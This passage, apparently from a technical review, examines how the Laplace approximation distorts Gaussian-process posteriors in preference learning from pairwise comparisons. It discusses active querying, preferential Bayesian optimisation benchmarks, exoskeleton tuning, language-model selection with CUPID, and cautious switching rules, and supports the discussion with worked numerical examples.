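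The linear model got low ratings because a linear reward cannot favour a moderate speed or angle, so the robot could not learn to aim at a target in the middle. Only the comparison with random questions tests the information-gain score, since both models in it used a GP.

In simulations with a car and a ball-tossing robot, the GP also learned faster from chosen questions than from random ones. That result depends partly on how Bıyık and colleagues built the test set. Most random trajectories are uninteresting; the car may hardly move, for example. They therefore tested on a deliberately varied set. They note that with a very large test set, random questions could look as good as chosen ones or better, because uninteresting trajectories would dominate the test set as they do the training data.

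In the golf study, questions chosen using a score computed from an approximate posterior beat random questions after only 15 answers. Every GP in these experiments used the Laplace approximation, so we can't tell whether EP or sampling would have led to better questions.

### Searching for the best item

Often the goal is to find the best item rather than to learn the whole reward function. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* aims to do this with as few comparisons as possible. After each answer, an acquisition function scores the candidates, and the person compares the highest-scoring one with the best item so far.

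One common acquisition function is the *upper confidence bound*, a value that the reward is unlikely to exceed. An item can have a high bound because its estimated reward is high or because the estimate is uncertain, so choosing the item with the highest bound balances using good regions against exploring unknown ones. This works only if the upper tail of the posterior is roughly accurate.

#### How a wrong bound sends the search to the border

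Suppose we measure rewards relative to a reference item fixed at zero. Item P has beaten the reference once, and nobody has compared item Q, which is far from both. Before any comparison, the rewards of P and Q were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the value that each reward exceeds with 2.5% probability.

| | s = 1, exact | s = 1, Laplace | s = 0.1, exact | s = 0.1, Laplace |
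|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, after one win | 2.24 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| Q, never compared | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

The exact bound is higher for P than for Q at both noise levels. At s = 0.1, the Laplace bound for P is less than half the correct value, because the approximation puts the mean too low and leaves out the long upper tail. The Laplace bound for Q is correct, since the posterior for Q is still the Gaussian prior. The search therefore moves away from P, which has just won a comparison, and towards Q, about which the comparisons give no information. In a bounded search region, the points farthest from the compared items are often on the border.

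Benavoli and colleagues observed this in their example with seven comparisons on a wavy one-dimensional function. In the first round, the two upper bounds peaked in almost the same place. In each of the next three rounds, they led to different choices. In the second, the exact bound peaked very close to the true maximum, while the Laplace bound sent the search to the border.

#### Benchmarks with simulated judges

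Benavoli and colleagues then repeated the one-dimensional experiment 20 times, with ten random starting comparisons, 100 rounds and three kinds of acquisition function. Using the exact posterior always led to better items than using the Laplace approximation. The gap was smallest for *Thompson sampling*, which draws one random reward function from the posterior and picks its highest point. Both methods used the same kernel settings, so the difference must come from the posterior.

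They also tested the methods on six standard functions with one to six features, again with 20 repeats and a budget of 100 comparisons. The exact posterior did best on every function with every acquisition function. This evidence is broader, but the kernel settings were chosen separately for each method, so they may explain some of the difference.

The exact method was also faster in these tests, which is surprising because Laplace's method needs little computation. Laplace's method was probably slower because the program computed the acquisition functions from 2,000 random samples, even though some of these functions have simple formulas when the posterior is Gaussian. The timings are therefore weak evidence of how fast a well-written Laplace program would be.

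One acquisition function adds a term that increases with the win probability but, as printed, subtracts the information gain. Takeno and colleagues suspect a misprint, because both quantities should be large, and they used a plus sign in their own tests.

Takeno and colleagues compared nine methods on 12 functions, with ten random starts for each. They measured *regret*, which is how far the recommended item falls short of the best one. The only method that used the Laplace approximation had the highest regret, and on three of the functions its regret was so high that its curve lay outside the plotted range.

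That method chose items by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which an item might exceed the best so far. Another method used the same rule with EP and did better. Because the two share a rule, comparing them is the clearest test of the posterior in the experiment. But the search with EP still often stalled because it kept asking about items that already looked good. Two other EP methods stalled on the Bukin and Ackley functions, which Takeno and colleagues attribute to EP's errors on pairs of items.

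Methods that sampled the exact posterior needed few comparisons, but most took much longer to compute each question. The hallucination method, which conditions on a single sample, needed about as few comparisons as the others and ran about as fast as the Gaussian methods. Thompson sampling from the exact posterior also ran fast, but on functions with four or six features it explored too widely and improved slowly. Even with an accurate posterior, the rule for choosing questions must therefore suit the problem.

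Both sets of benchmarks used simulated, extremely consistent judges, the case in which the Laplace approximation does worst. The results are strong evidence against using it to optimise with a reliable judge, but they do not show how large the loss would be with people who often change their minds.

Research on acquisition functions continues separately from research on the posterior. The *knowledge gradient*, for example, scores a question by how much its answer is expected to raise the highest estimated reward. Earlier work approximated it for comparisons. Wu and Gardner derive it exactly, but they assume a Gaussian posterior and leave a version for skew Gaussian processes to future work.

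### Recent applications

#### Tuning an exoskeleton

*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to tune a motorised device that helps people walk. Six parameters describe how strongly the device pushes the hip at each point in a step. Five healthy people walked on a treadmill, tried two settings at a time and said which they preferred. After 20 comparisons, each person compared the tuned setting with random ones without being told that testing had begun.

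People preferred the tuned setting in 90.7% of these tests, though less often when the random setting resembled it. Compared with walking without the device, the tuned assistance also lowered metabolic rate by about 15% and heart rate by 6–8%, but only two or three people took part in those trials. These results are encouraging for about 20 minutes of tuning. However, a random setting is easy to beat, and neither the preference tests nor the physiological measurements show whether the posterior was accurate.

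The posterior may be inaccurate because Liu and colleagues fixed σ at 0.1 in advance, with a prior variance of at most 1. For two very different settings, s is then about a tenth of τ, a ratio at which Laplace's method makes large errors. If real people are less consistent than this, the model also misestimates how informative each answer is.

Two parts of the algorithm use more than the order of the rewards. The program picks both settings for the next comparison by their upper confidence bounds, giving uncertainty more weight for one than for the other. It also draws most of its candidates from a distribution centred on settings with high estimated rewards, weighting each tried setting in proportion to the exponential of its estimated reward. If one of two very different settings has beaten the other once, the Laplace estimates give the winner only 1.4 times the loser's weight, compared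 with about 3.1 times under the exact posterior means. The search therefore concentrates on good settings more slowly than it should.

When someone cannot choose between settings, Liu and colleagues' program records one win for each. This happens to help because the Laplace approximation is accurate for such mixed results even at low noise.

#### Choosing among language models

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* describes a program that helps someone find a language model they like. The person sees answers from two models, says which is better and may add a remark such as "I need a cheap model". The person's objective is hidden, so the program keeps a probability for each of several possible objectives and a GP posterior for the rewards under each one. It scores every model by an upper confidence bound averaged over the objectives, adjusts the score for the person's remarks and the model's price, and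 shows the two highest-scoring models next.

In simulations with 25 models and 20 artificial users, CUPID found a suitable model in every run. The most reliable alternative, which mostly picked the current favourite and sometimes explored at random, succeeded in 80% of runs in three of the four setups and in all runs of the fourth. In a blind study with 51 people, participants rated CUPID's selections about the same as or higher than those of a method that ignored price, and CUPID's selections cost less.

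The main experiments compare CUPID with other selection algorithms but not with a version of CUPID that uses a better posterior, even though the program depends on the probabilities in at least two places.

- **Learning the objective.** After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each objective by the win probability it gave to that answer. Suppose there are two equally likely objectives. Under one, the exact chance that model u wins is 95.5%, and under the other it is 4.5%. If u wins, the probability of the first objective should rise from 50% to 95.5%. If Laplace's method gives 72% and 28% instead, it rises only to 72%.
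- **Weighing quality against price.** Suppose an expensive model has beaten a cheap one once, with τ = 1 and s = 0.1. The expected lead of the expensive model is 0.79, but the Laplace estimate is 0.24. If the difference in price counts for 0.5 on the same scale, the exact posterior favours the expensive model and the approximation favours the cheap one, leaving aside the bonus for uncertainty.

Speed is not a strong reason to accept these errors here. With 125 models, each round took 8.5 seconds because the language models were slow to answer, and the program's own calculations took only 0.7 seconds of that. The Gibbs sampler that Takeno and colleagues timed took about half a second for a single posterior, and ten or twenty comparisons from one person make a small sampling problem. With the exoskeleton, people spend much longer walking than the program would need to draw samples.

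#### Following the slope

When *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* follows the slope of the estimated reward, the Laplace approximation affects the direction of that slope less than its size. After a single comparison with reward difference d, the posterior mean at any item x is

E(f(x)) = Cov(f(x), d)/τ² · E(d).

The Laplace estimate has the same form, with the MAP value of d in place of E(d). At s = 0.1 and τ = 1, every estimated reward is therefore 30% of its correct value. The slope has exactly the right direction but is also only 30% as steep as it should be.

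With several comparisons, the Laplace approximation no longer shrinks all reward gaps equally. It strongly compresses the gap for a pair in which one item always wins, but is nearly right for a pair with mixed results. This can turn the slope towards the wrong items. A method that chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the slope also needs an accurate covariance.

### Avoiding uncertain rewards, or asking again

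A cautious system might keep using its current item until the posterior probability that another item is better reaches at least 90%. Suppose it repeatedly asks a person to compare the two, and the new item wins every time. The table shows how many wins the system needs before it switches, assuming τ = 1.

| Noise | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 3 wins | 3 wins |
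| s = 0.1 | 1 win | 42 wins |

A single win from the more reliable judge makes the new item 96.8% likely to be better. The approximation gives 73% after one win and 85% after ten. The system would ask a person the same question dozens of times, even though the first answer was enough to decide. If it could not ask again, it would reject a better item.

For items that lose, the same error makes a system take too much risk. At s = 0.1, Laplace's method gives a 2.4% chance that the loser is worse by more than 1, while the exact chance is 32%. A robot that accepts a small risk of a very bad movement could therefore choose a movement it should avoid.

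A correct overall ranking does not by itself make a system safe if the system is cautious about winners and careless about losers. Widening all the error bars by the same factor would not fix this, because it would make the system more cautious about losers but also require even more evidence before the system trusted a winner.

These errors could matter for language models too, because some of their reward models, such as those in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* and *RewardUQ*, also estimate uncertainty. The numbers in this section assume a GP prior with known settings, so they do not carry over directly to such models. The size of the errors also depends on the annotators. A Gaussian may describe the uncertainty well when annotators often disagree about the same pair, because the noise is then high. If the answers differ so much in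 quality that almost everyone agrees, the posterior is skewed, and a selection rule based on the Laplace approximation could use a large share of its queries on pairs that people have already decided.
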